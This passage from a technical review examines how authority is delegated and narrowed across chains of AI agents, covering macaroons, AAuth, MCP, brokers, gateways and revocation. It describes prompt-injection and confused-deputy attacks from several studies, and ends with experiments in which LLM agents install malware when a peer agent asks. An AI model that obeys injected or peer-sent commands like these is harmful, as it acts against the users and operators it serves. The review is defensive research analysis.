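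The orchestrator now passes "restart payments, ten minutes" to the specialist. The specialist receives the intersection of the orchestrator's three permissions, the one permission in the grant, and the specialist's own ceiling. If that ceiling includes restarting payments, the result is {restart payments}. If the orchestrator's own authority expires in seven minutes, the specialist's does too, even though the grant was for ten. An intersection contains only what is in all of its sets, so no agent can end up with a permission that the engineer lacked, however long the chain becomes.

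The specialist can no longer read the logs either. This fits David C's rule about agents that read customers' text, though the orchestrator still holds both permissions.

An agent that uses the engineer's login for some calls and its own account for others effectively holds all five permissions from the two sets, including refunds and checkout restarts. Like Hardy's compiler, it then has two sources of authority. Bundled requests can cause a similar error. Under Jones, a request for several scopes at several services covers every combination, so requesting "read" and "restart" at payments and checkout means requesting four rights, including restarting checkout. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

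In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) check the intersection at each request, whereas a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it. They store users, agents, delegations and resources as a graph. An agent may view a folder if a chain of delegations connects it to a user who may view that folder and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent can read his design documents while it has a session in the engineering area. When the hour ends or the session closes, the intersection becomes empty and access stops.

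The graph can also cap the number of further delegations, so that a cap of zero would stop the specialist from starting its own sub-agents, or require several people to approve a delegation before it is accepted. However, it assumes a central trust domain that all the agents can reach. The published rule also requires only that some authorised user delegated to the agent, not that the current user did. If two engineers share one specialist, the shop therefore has to make sure that a task for one cannot use the other's access.

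Intersections are easy to compute when everyone uses the same labels. But if the orchestrator holds "manage payments" and wants to pass on "restart payments", the system needs an ordering of permissions to establish that "restart payments" is narrower. Ibrahim and Li leave each domain to define that ordering, so two companies that connect their agents would have to agree on it.

### How a macaroon keeps its restrictions

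If the orchestrator could narrow its token's permissions by editing the token, the specialist could reverse the edit. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) solved this with a token that any holder can restrict but no recipient can loosen. The token relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

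The payments platform keeps a secret root key K. To create a macaroon, it picks a random identifier N and computes a signature from the two. Whoever adds a restriction, which the paper calls a caveat, uses the previous signature as the key for the next one:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  N)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "service = payments")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = restart")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 20:10")
```

Suppose the platform adds the first caveat and gives the orchestrator the identifier, that caveat and s1. The orchestrator adds the other two and sends the specialist the identifier, all three caveats and s3, but not s1 or s2. When the specialist requests a restart, the platform recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s3. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

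The specialist can't remove the time limit or change "20:10" to "23:00", because either change requires s2, the key used in the last step, which it can't recover from s3. It can use s3 as a key to add a fourth caveat, but adding a looser time limit has no effect. The platform requires every caveat to hold, so a request at 21:00 still fails. This protection applies only to those who never had the earlier signature. The orchestrator still has s1, so a thief who breaks into it gets the wider token.

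A caveat can also require proof from somebody else, which Birgisson and colleagues regard as their main innovation. For example, the platform could require an approval service to confirm the engineer's consent. The caveat contains a fresh key in two encrypted copies, one for the approval service and one for the platform. After the engineer agrees, the approval service uses its copy to create a second macaroon, perhaps valid for one minute. The software binds this macaroon to the original, so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse the proof elsewhere, and the specialist submits both together. If the platform adds the caveat before issuing the original macaroon, neither agent can skip approval, whereas a caveat added by the orchestrator restricts only the specialist.

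The main drawback is that only the platform can verify its macaroons. Verification requires the root key, and anyone who has that key can create or alter tokens, so the shop couldn't safely give it to an auditor or another company. The paper's justification for this drawback is speed. On its test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and generating a new RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds, about 19,000 times as long. That justification is weaker now because newer signature schemes create keys much faster, and a language model takes far longer than either operation to decide what to do.

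Madden (2024) describes software that accepts ordinary OAuth fields as caveats and applies the earliest expiry time. He also cites the lack of any standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

### Biscuit tokens and a central issuer

Biscuit, a newer token format, allows the same kind of narrowing with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the token's first block, which includes a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder adds a block containing restrictions and a new public key for the next holder, and signs it with the private key. Anyone who has the issuer's public key can check the signatures block by block. Birgisson and colleagues had already outlined a similar public-key version of their design, and noted that it would remove the design's main disadvantage.

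The shop could also send every request for a narrower token to its login server, as in token exchange. The three approaches differ in ways that matter to a chain of agents:

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Exchange through a central issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing offline | Yes | Yes | No, every new token needs a request to the issuer |
| Who can verify | Only the service that created the token | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone with the issuer's public key if the token is signed, otherwise only the issuer |
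| Revocation before expiry | The service deletes the key or keeps a list | Each service has to check a list of revoked tokens | The issuer can refuse further exchanges, but services have to check back on tokens it has already issued |
| Privacy | The service learns of the delegation only when someone uses the token | Later holders can read earlier restrictions | The issuer sees every step but can hide the chain from the service |

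Offline narrowing helps when the specialist has to hand over work while the login server is down, or to many sub-agents at once. But it leaves no central record of which tokens exist, so the shop may not know what to revoke after a break-in. Exchanging tokens through a central issuer provides that record but doesn't necessarily solve the revocation problem. According to Jones, an exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the shop cancels the engineer's token at 8:03, the specialist's token keeps working until 8:10, unless the shop has built a way to pass on the cancellation.

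The privacy risks differ too. The operator of a central issuer can see which agents a person uses, for which services and when. AAuth allows this at one server, chosen by the person, in order to prevent it elsewhere. That server's operator can see every authorisation it grants, but the server should give each service a different pseudonym for the person, so that two services can't match their records. The shop would probably not mind its own login server holding all this information about its engineers, but a consumer with agents at twenty companies might.

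An Internet-Draft published through the IETF would bring offline narrowing into OAuth. Its tokens list the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use, so the specialist's token could allow the restart tool with "payments" as its only target. A holder with the right to delegate can derive a token with equal or narrower authority, within limits on lifetime and chain length. Any enforcement point that has the original issuer's key can verify the derived token without a network connection.

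### Tying a token to one program

Even a perfectly narrowed token may be a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. Someone who copies the specialist's macaroon from a log file, for example, can restart payments until ten past eight. The usual remedy is a sender-constrained token, which works only for a program that can prove it has a particular private key.

With mutual TLS, the specialist and the platform both present certificates when they open a connection. The login server puts a fingerprint of the specialist's certificate in the token, and the platform checks that it matches the certificate on the connection. A thief without the private key can't open such a connection. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) does something similar without client certificates. The token contains a fingerprint of the specialist's public key, and the specialist signs a short statement for each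 request, giving the method, the web address, the time and a unique number. Someone who captures both the token and the statement can only repeat the same kind of request to the same address for a short time, and a server that records the numbers can refuse those repeats.

Both methods require the specialist to have a key already, which workload identity supplies. Under SPIFFE, a widely used standard, the infrastructure that runs a program checks facts such as its machine and account, then issues a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically, so nobody has to copy a password into a configuration file. Hardt points out that such systems operate inside one enterprise's trust domain, so they suit the shop's own specialist better than one belonging to the payment provider.

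Hardt also objects that mutual TLS authenticates a connection and not the individual requests sent over it. In AAuth, the agent signs every request. The signature covers the method, host, path and key information, so an attacker can't reuse it for another operation or server. For an ordinary service, the signature doesn't have to cover the request body unless the service demands it. A payments platform should demand this if it reads the name of the service to restart from the body, because otherwise someone who intercepts the request could change the name.

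These methods all identify a program, so they can't distinguish between local sub-agents that share one process and one key. Binding also doesn't help when injected text causes the specialist itself to request the restart, because the specialist then signs the request with the correct key.

### What MCP covers and what AAuth would add

MCP's authorisation specification, revised in July 2026, covers the last step of the chain, from an agent's software to a tool server, and uses OAuth 2.1. The June 2025 revision already required clients to name the server they want a token for. It also required servers to reject tokens not issued for them and barred them from passing a client's token on to other services. A log-reading tool therefore can't reuse the specialist's token at the payments platform.

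In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that MCP, like A2A, standardises coarse scopes and login at each endpoint, but that other mechanisms are needed to tie authority to particular operations. Ibrahim and Li note that OAuth 2.1 protects token exchanges better than OAuth 2.0 but treats delegation and scope the same way. MCP can establish that the specialist may use the restart tool, but each deployer has to decide how the orchestrator's authority should shrink on the way to the specialist.

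AAuth is an attempt to answer this question. The draft's eleventh revision, from 25 September 2026, is an individual proposal without formal standing. The proposal is changing quickly; Hardt described four ways of accessing a service in July and five in September. A "person server" represents the engineer, handles consent and issues tokens, binding each one to an agent's key.

Sub-agents may not contact the person server directly. The orchestrator obtains a token that identifies the engineer but carries the specialist's key, and passes it to the specialist. The specialist presents it to the payments platform, which replies with a signed statement of the access required. The specialist returns that statement to the orchestrator, which can refuse or narrow the request before sending it to the person server. If the engineer's consent to the orchestrator covers a restart, the server issues a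 token that only the specialist can use. A specialist can't create its own sub-agents, so this arrangement is always one level deep, and longer chains have to use independent agents with separate grants. Withdrawing the orchestrator's grant blocks the specialist's next authorisation, but tokens already issued remain valid until they expire, normally within an hour.

AAuth rejects the intersection rule for those longer chains. Hardt gives the example of a flight-booking service that asks a payment processor to charge a card. The traveller has no permission to operate the processor directly, so limiting downstream permissions to a subset of the traveller's would block an ordinary purchase. The objection is sound, and the shop has the same problem if restarting payments requires a change to a configuration store that the engineer can't touch. But a service that adds its own authority to a customer's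 request is doing what Hardy's compiler did. For these steps, AAuth relies on the person server's separate judgement of each one and on each service's own policy, so safety depends on how good those decisions are rather than on a fixed subset rule.

To support that judgement, the engineer can approve a "mission", a plain-language description of the task such as "Fix the slow checkout, but don't interrupt customers who are paying". Hardt says missions are deliberately not a policy language, because companies have repeatedly failed to agree on machine-readable definitions of appropriate access. A mission may also list approved tools, but for tools that run locally the list only records what the engineer agreed to. The token is still the only hard control, and it applies to remote services.

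The drafts also disagree about who may consent. Hardt allows an AI agent to consent on the person's behalf under an organisation's policy. Kumar (2026), in an August draft for OAuth, requires authenticated human consent and prohibits presenting an automated policy decision as that consent. A shop that wanted the engineer to approve the restart personally could rely on Kumar's rule, but under AAuth it would have to configure the person server to require the engineer's approval.

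### Authorisation propagation

Tokens specify what one agent may do at one moment. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) examines what must hold across an entire job. Its model has sets of people, agents and data resources. The function auth(s, r, t) returns "allow" or "deny" for subject s and resource r at time t, and delegate(s₁, s₂, t) returns the permissions that one party passes to another. A job is a graph whose nodes are actions, such as retrieving or combining data, and whose arrows show data moving from one action to the next.

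Authorisation propagation is the problem of keeping a multi-agent job as a whole within its limits while the agents choose their actions as they go. Every authorisation check may return "allow" and the job may still break the rules. Tallam argues that this problem would remain even if developers eliminated prompt injection, because it comes from the structure of the work and doesn't require an attacker. Tallam divides it into transitive delegation, temporal validity and aggregation inference.

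Transitive delegation concerns how much authority reaches each agent in the chain. Tallam requires that authority never accumulates, that the person's own permission is necessary but not sufficient, and that someone can revoke a delegation at any point. The intersection rule meets the first two requirements. Revocation is harder when an agent serves several people. If two engineers have delegated to the same specialist agent and one leaves the company, the agent should lose that engineer's authority but keep the other's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that handles this by maintaining access as long as one independent path of authorisation remains.

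Temporal validity concerns when the system checks an engineer's rights. Checking once at the start of the job is simple, but the rights may change before the restart. Checking at every access detects the change but may leave the job half finished. Checking only before delivering the result prevents improper disclosure but comes too late to stop a restart. Tallam regards the choice as a policy decision but firmly favours checking at every access.

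The reason is that an agent making v calls per second can make v × T unauthorised calls if its token remains valid for T seconds after the shop withdraws permission. At one call per second, withdrawing permission nine minutes before the token expires still allows 540 calls. Tallam cites a formal analysis by Parakhin that instead limits the number of uses, which caps the unauthorised calls however fast the agent works. For a restart, the natural limit is one use. However, somebody has to count the uses, and a token that agents copy and check offline can't do that alone.

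Limiting the number of restarts also helps with a problem that Zhou and Zhang raise. If the platform restarts the service but the confirmation is lost, the agent doesn't know whether the restart happened and may try again. Without the limit, a second request within the permitted ten minutes would go through and interrupt customers again.

Aggregation inference is the hardest of Tallam's problems. An agent may be allowed to read each of several sources, even though together they reveal something the person should not see. One of the shop's agents might read which customer numbers had payments declined, and another might read the names behind those numbers. A summary of both would list customers who seem short of money. Tallam reports an attack that split requests into harmless-looking parts and succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios. The problem predates AI, but agents make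 it worse because nobody can specify in advance which sources they will find or what a language model will infer from them.

Omissions can also mislead. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of the liabilities that could affect a company's valuation. The retrieval agent is rightly barred from opening a restricted memo about one of them. The analyst may receive a summary that leaves out the memo, but the summary must not appear complete.

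*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, explains why tokens do so little about this. Authority follows one graph, from the person through the agents to the tool, while information follows another, from documents and tool outputs to wherever an agent sends it. Attenuation narrows authority, so it has little effect on combinations that arise in the information graph. The review names enforcement while agents are running and limits on aggregation as the two main unsolved gaps. Tallam also offers only partial measures, such as recording which sources contributed to a result and forbidding particular combinations.

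Tallam observed ordinary software breaking these rules on a commercial AI platform. When the platform failed to attach a user's session to a particular workspace, it gave the session access to all workspaces, and an interface reported success even though the attachment had failed. In set terms, the software treated a missing ceiling as the set of everything, when it should have treated it as the empty set. The engineers fixed the errors. This is one company's experience, described by an author who works for an AI firm, but it shows that the intersection rule can fail without an attack or a broken signature.

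### Harm within the permitted scope

Even if the shop gives the specialist a token that is tied to the specialist's own key and allows only one restart of the payments service within ten minutes, the specialist can still restart it while four hundred customers are paying. Attenuation rules out refunds and a checkout restart, but it can't ensure that the specialist restarts payments at a good time.

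Cryptography also cannot determine whether the shop chose the right permission in the first place. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which software selects a token's scopes by comparing their meaning with the task, and note that this selection may depend on a model. Cryptography then prevents later agents from widening the scopes, but if the model wrongly included refunds at the start, every signature in the chain will still be valid.

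Least privilege is also harder to define for an agent than for a fixed program, because the permissions a task needs depend on the agent's plan. The specialist might fix the memory shortage by restarting the service or by giving it more memory. If the shop allows both, the specialist has more authority than either plan requires. If the shop allows only the restart, it has chosen the remedy before anyone has diagnosed the fault, and may have ruled out the one that would have avoided disrupting customers.

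Separate grants can do harm together, too. If the shop runs a main payments service and a backup, two engineers might investigate the slowdown through different agents, one allowed to restart the main service and the other allowed to restart the backup. Either restart alone is safe because the other service keeps running, but if both happen within the same minute, nobody can pay. Neither token is too broad, and intersecting their permissions would not reveal the conflict, because it comes from the timing of two permitted actions. A system that keeps a history of actions, such as Bounded Agents, can reject a dangerous combination, but only if somebody has thought to write a rule against it and both requests pass through the same point of control.

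## Prototype authorisation systems and what their tests measured

Researchers have built working software from several of these ideas, most of it published in 2026, and tested it with attacks. They often report that no attack succeeded, but the strength of that evidence depends on which attacks they tried and which parts of the system they assumed were safe. Dantuluri and Sundi make the strictest assumption, that the attacker already controls the model. Security then depends entirely on the software around the model, not on the model's ability to resist prompt injection.

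### What four common products provide

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from this standard. An agent's authority must trace back to a person and narrow at every handover. Its credentials must belong to one program, expire quickly and renew automatically. The operator must be able to revoke them promptly and trace every action afterwards. Software outside the model must make each authorisation decision.

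They compared MCP and three toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, against this list. For LangGraph, they ran a real workflow, replaced the model with a script that issued the attacker's tool calls, and checked whether the tools ran. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that executes tools. They judged MCP from its July 2026 authorisation specification.

By default, the three toolkits met none of the eight requirements and stopped none of the four threats. None claims to be an authorisation system, so the result means that developers have to add one. MCP did somewhat better because its tokens are short-lived and work at only one server, but it doesn't narrow authority between agents. The MCP scores are less reliable than the rest because Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP once as a product and once as a standard, and the two ratings disagree about key renewal, revocation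 and audit.

The LangGraph result is firmer because the code ran, and a separate audit supports it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangGraph, its sister toolkit LangChain, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. In one demonstration, a scripted model output calls a tool to replace a merchant's payout account with the attacker's. LangChain confirms that the tool exists, accepts the well-formed account number and makes the change in a simulated shop. All the audited toolkits let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a call with particular values is allowed.

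### The broker and its tests

Dantuluri and Sundi's remedy is a broker, written in about 160 lines of Python, that sits between the agents and their tools and combines macaroon-style restrictions with token exchange. In the checkout example, the engineer's login would produce a token for the job. The orchestrator would delegate the restart by proving its workload identity to the broker, which would issue a short-lived token that only the specialist can use and that permits only a restart of payments. The specialist would then send its request through the broker. The broker checks the token's signature, expiry and revocation status, confirms which agent is presenting it, verifies that the token permits the request, and logs the whole delegation chain. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

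The broker resisted 11 attacks on its own design, including attempts to forge a token, remove a restriction, delegate a token that belonged to another agent, and use a token derived from a revoked one. It also accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. This is little evidence of the cryptography's strength, since nobody expects to guess a valid code in 200,000 tries, but it suggests that the checking code doesn't accept malformed tokens by mistake.

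Dantuluri and Sundi then measured how much damage a compromised sub-agent could do. They generated 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 combinations of tool and resource. An ordinary bearer token let the sub-agent reach all 8,100, while the broker limited it to those its delegated task covered, 1.5 on average. The set-up largely determined both numbers, because the bearer token gave access to everything and the tasks were small. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this, and put more weight on the second number not growing when the company adds systems. That property is valuable, but it follows from the design, so the simulation mainly confirms that the code implements the design correctly.

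In one further test, an attacker who presented the specialist's workload identity along with its stolen token passed every check, because the broker has no other way to recognise the specialist. Binding a token to a program is therefore only as strong as the system that issues the program's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi treat that system as trusted and report the result as a limit of their design. In the shop's case, a break-in on the machine where the specialist runs could undo the protection against token theft, although the thief would still get only the specialist's narrow permissions.

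The small broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to answer. But none of the tests used a live model, and the broker handles abstract tool-resource pairs, which a real deployment would have to match to actual commands. Dantuluri and Sundi tested this broker, not their employer's product, LLM Shield, which they describe as applying the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

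### When the attacker wants the delegated action

The broker stops a confused deputy only when the attacker wants an action outside the delegated task, so Dantuluri and Sundi's claim that it blocks confused deputies is too broad. If text in a log leads the specialist to restart payments at the busiest minute, the broker allows the request because it matches the token. The broker still meets Dantuluri and Sundi's main standard, because the agent never exceeds its authority.

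Checking the values in each request closes part of this gap. Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, compares them with lists and limits that the operator sets in advance. It refused the payout change because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's list. It also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, though an earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", because such a value never counts as greater than the limit. A second AI model then spent 40 rounds trying to defeat the control and was given the reason for each refusal. All 29 of the model's unauthorised requests failed.

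A fixed list of allowed values is awkward when the right value depends on the task. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead checks where a value came from. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and a planted transaction record supplies a different recipient, the software refuses the payment because that name appears only in untrusted text. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with 949 attacked cases. The checks reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. They also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively.

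The checks alone do not explain GPT-5.4's zero. Both models ran under the same rules, and some of GPT-4o's remaining failures came from gaps in those rules, such as a sensitive value that nobody had marked for checking. GPT-5.4 apparently didn't make the calls that would have exploited those gaps. Under Dantuluri and Sundi's standard, where the attacker controls the model, the result for GPT-4o, the weaker model, is more informative.

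Neither approach helps with the badly timed restart, because "payments" is the correct value and the engineer's own task supports it. Preventing it would require a rule about the state of the service, such as one that refuses restarts while customers are paying, or a person who knows that state.

### Refusing harmful combinations

An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that are each permitted. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this with a gateway outside the model that records each session's actions. A security team sorts the tools into classes such as "read", "write" and "send externally", and lists the pairs of classes that must not occur together. If an agent has read a confidential document and then tries to email an outsider, the gateway blocks the email, although it would allow either action alone. An attacker could try to avoid the forbidden pair by copying the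 document into a file and sending that to a colleague, so the gateway can also block longer ordered sequences.

When one agent delegates to another, the delegated task gets only the permissions that both agents have, and both agents' lists of forbidden combinations apply. The shop could use this to enforce David C's rule by forbidding a restart in any session that has read text from customers. The session also has budgets, including limits on irreversible effects and on the number of delegation steps. Delegating a task doesn't reset these budgets, because a sub-agent inherits what its parent has already used. In one test, the gateway refused a third money transfer in a session limited to two. For high-impact actions, the gateway requires a single-use approval tied to the exact action, its parameters and the session, which would settle several details that A2A leaves open.

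Muruaga proves that no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, under three demanding assumptions. Every prohibited outcome must require at least one pair of actions on a list of forbidden pairs, the list must stay fixed during the session, and the gateway must decide on requests one at a time. The proof works because the gateway never admits the second action of a forbidden pair after recording the first. Writing a complete list is the difficult part. When Muruaga removed a single pair, the success rate of data theft in one benchmark rose from zero to 39.9%.

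The evaluation used three public benchmarks, and the results differ sharply by type of attack:

| Benchmark and attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |
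| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 60.4% measures the weakness in the broker's claim about confused deputy attacks. Each of these attacks needs only one action, which the agent has permission to take, and the history of earlier actions gives no reason to refuse it. Muruaga places such cases outside the design and leaves them to checks on values. The stealthy attacks that got through involved two data-export tools that the benchmark had labelled as "write". An existing rule would have caught these attacks if the tools had been labelled correctly, so the protection depends on somebody classifying each tool correctly.

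In the first two benchmarks, Muruaga ran no model and only checked whether the rules would allow the attacker's tool. For AgentDojo, a script inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate step. This simulates a fully compromised model, though a real attacker could mix hostile and legitimate steps over a longer period. In 12 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the attacker created a calendar event, which the gateway couldn't distinguish from the write operations the task required.

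The gateway also blocked useful work. In AgentDojo tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person was available to approve those actions.

The history covers only one session. Muruaga confirmed that an agent can read a document in one session and send it in another without triggering the rule. Two engineers whose agents restart the main and backup payments services would probably be in separate sessions too. Muruaga designed both the defence and the adaptive attacks, but has published the code and data, so others can try stronger ones.

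### Controlling which agents may make contact

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) controls which agents may talk to one another, whereas the prototypes described so far check what an agent does with its tools. Users register their agents with a central service called the Provider and write a contact policy for each. For example, the payment provider's specialist might accept contact only from the shop's orchestrator. If the policy allows contact, the Provider releases a one-time key, which the two agents use to set up a token. They then communicate directly until the token expires or reaches its maximum number of requests.

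Syros and colleagues built eight simulated attackers. The system stopped seven, including one with an expired token, one with a token issued to another agent, and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token and was not blocked until it reached the token's limit. This period of access is an accepted risk in the design. Users can shorten it by allowing fewer requests per token, but this requires more calls to the Provider. With ten requests per token and agents on different continents, the protocol added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes.

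These results complement Muruaga's and can't be ranked against them. SAGA's token records the caller, an expiry time and a quota, but no operation, so an attacker who takes over an approved orchestrator can request any operation from the specialist until the quota runs out. Muruaga's gateway restricts operations but relies on other software to identify the agents. An agent can also defeat SAGA's identity check by giving its keys to an accomplice, much as a stolen workload identity defeats the broker's check.

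All these designs assume that their central component is honest. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), which shares two authors with the SAGA paper, examines what happens if SAGA's Provider isn't. A compromised Provider can register users without verifying that they are real people, release keys to agents that the policy excludes, or quietly discard a request to shut an agent down. Spreading each decision over many servers, so that a dishonest minority can't change it, prevents this but cuts throughput to roughly 1% of the original for the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps about 95% of the throughput, and sending it test requests keeps about 85%, but these methods only detect cheating. Laws and colleagues also suggest a hybrid design, which would let a shop that only needs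 to protect the power to restart payments use the slower method for that alone.

### Withdrawing a delegation

Suppose the shop's checkout and refunds orchestrators share a specialist, and the shop withdraws the checkout orchestrator's delegation. Disabling the specialist would interrupt legitimate refund work. But if the specialist has passed a task to an agent at the payment provider, and the shop follows only its own records, that agent may wrongly stay active.

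Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result with a graph G of agents and delegations. An agent is "reachable" if an unbroken chain of delegations connects it to an original source of authority. Withdrawing the delegation e should disable these agents:

```
reachable(G) − reachable(G without e)
```

The specialist keeps working because it is still reachable through the refunds orchestrator. An agent stops if its only chain included the withdrawn delegation, whichever company operates it.

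Liu and colleagues tested this on workflows built with LangGraph. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, their rule preserved the agent in every case, whereas disabling everything below the withdrawn delegation cut it off each time. In a wider set of 1,960 withdrawals, following only one organisation's records gave the right answer 49% of the time and missed all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary. The rule's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the rule itself defines the right answer. The 320 cases also come from repeated runs of just 25 combinations of workflow and input, so they don't show how often real systems would make these mistakes.

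When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the software has to remove all of them before recalculating which agents keep their authority. If the shop withdraws both orchestrators' delegations and its software considers each separately, it counts the other delegation as still supporting the specialist each time, so the specialist keeps its authority although nobody authorises it any more. In random graphs, considering withdrawals separately missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of the sampled sets.

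VERA determines who should lose authority, but doesn't communicate that decision or stop work that has already left the agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that has placed a message in another company's queue. The controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but the queued job still runs. They add a block at the service that would carry out the action, which refuses anything still relying on the withdrawn authority. In their tests, the late action went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in the run that only withdrew authority at its source. It failed in the two runs that added the block. The tests didn't involve outside companies' services, so they show that the logic works but not that cloud providers would install such a block. If a service can't confirm that it has stopped,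 their system reports the outcome as indeterminate, which is more useful to the engineer than being wrongly told that the work has stopped.

### When a correct refusal strands the user

All of these tests count a refused attack as a success. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, object that a correct refusal can leave the user worse off. In their example, a user asks an assistant to secure a rented flat. The assistant is allowed to pay a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed, and to send only the required documents. It pays the deposit, then hands the document stage to the letting agency's AI agent, which demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly detects the excessive demand and ends the job. The user's data is safe, but they lose the deposit and get only an error message.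 A person handling the application could have negotiated with the agency, or decided that the deposit was worth the loss of privacy.

The same could happen at the shop if the specialist's permission expired after it took the payments service offline to prepare for a restart. Bhatia and Neuman report no experiments, but their argument reveals a gap in the evidence above. AgentDojo records whether the agent completed a task, so a job refused at the start counts the same as one stopped after the agent has paid the deposit.

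The failure in the rental case was partly due to the monitor, which could have refused the demand without ending the job. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's software gives the agent the reason for a refusal, so the agent can look for a permitted alternative, such as offering the agency the standard documents.

Recovery steps help when the agent can't continue. Database designers traditionally pair each step of a long transaction with a compensating action that undoes it. Agent systems that borrow this idea keep the compensating actions in the orchestrator's plan, which an outside agent never sees. Bhatia and Neuman would put them in the token, so that permission to take a payment service offline always comes with permission and instructions to restore it. The undo permission also needs limits, since an attacker could exploit a token that issues refunds. Bhatia and Neuman suspect, though nobody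 has measured it, that developers would be tempted to weaken the checks that prevent mistakes if recovery were easy, and they propose recording every recovery against the agent that caused it.

A token can't recover a forfeited deposit, however, and Zhou and Zhang add that revoking access can't recall information that someone already has. It is better to delay irreversible steps. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and seeking separate approval if the resulting plan needs more access. The assistant could obtain the agency's full list of documents before paying. This would catch an honest misunderstanding, but a compromised agent could still change the list afterwards. It would be safer for a third party to hold the deposit until both sides have met the agreed terms, but the agency might refuse because the deposit is what takes the flat off the market.

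When a loss is unavoidable, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to ask the user before it stops. It would summarise what it has completed and undone, what is still pending and what can't be reversed, then let the user choose which loss to accept. Muruaga's results give some idea of the benefit, since simulated approval recovered 5.3 of the 13.9 points of lost task completion. But a real user, unlike a simulated one, may be asleep when the agency's deadline passes. A dishonest agency could also exploit this choice by taking the deposit and then counting on the user to hand over the bank history to avoid losing the money. Users could reduce both problems by deciding before the job starts which data the agent must never send and what it should do if they don't answer in time.

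## Laboratory experiments on whether agents trust other agents

Many of the prototype tests replaced the model with a script that issued the attacker's requests. This is a fair test of the software around a model, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would obey a bad request from another agent. Laboratory experiments with live models try to measure that. In these experiments, "trust" means only that an agent acts on another agent's message without checking it.

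### A harmful command from a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make each of 18 models available in July 2025 install malware. The command arrived by one of three routes. In the first, a user typed it to an agent that could use the computer's terminal. In the second, an innocent user asked the agent about a document in which an attacker had hidden the command as white text on a white background. In the third, the agent that read the document could not use the terminal, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

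Every model ran the malware at least once when a peer agent asked. That doesn't mean every attempt succeeded. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts on each model, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. Their detailed results also allow a finer count, by combination of model and prompt:

| Source of the command | Models that ran it at least once | Approximate share of model and prompt combinations that worked |
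|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 | 74% |
| A hidden passage in a document | 15 of 18 | 58% |
| A peer agent | 18 of 18 | 81% |

On this count, models obeyed a peer modestly more often than a user, and a few cautious models account for most of the difference. Llama 4 refused all six prompts when they came from the user or the document, but ran the command for four of the six when a peer sent them. Claude 4 Sonnet ran it for one of six prompts from the user, one from the document and four from a peer. Some models obeyed the user slightly more often, such as GPT-4.1 mini, which obeyed the user on all six prompts and the peer on five.

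The study by Lupinacci and colleagues shows that splitting work between two agents can defeat a model's refusals, but not that the cause is deference to other agents. They argue that they isolated trust between agents because each agent had the same internal structure in all three conditions, but the receiving agent's standing instructions and the wording of the message also changed. The instructions said that other agents would call on it to carry out operations, which makes such a request look routine. The user's prompt and the hidden passage surrounded the command with odd spellings or orders to act without asking permission, whereas the peer sent only the command. A model that refused the first two may have been reacting to the suspicious wording. A cleaner test would send the same bare command under the same standing instructions and change only the named sender.

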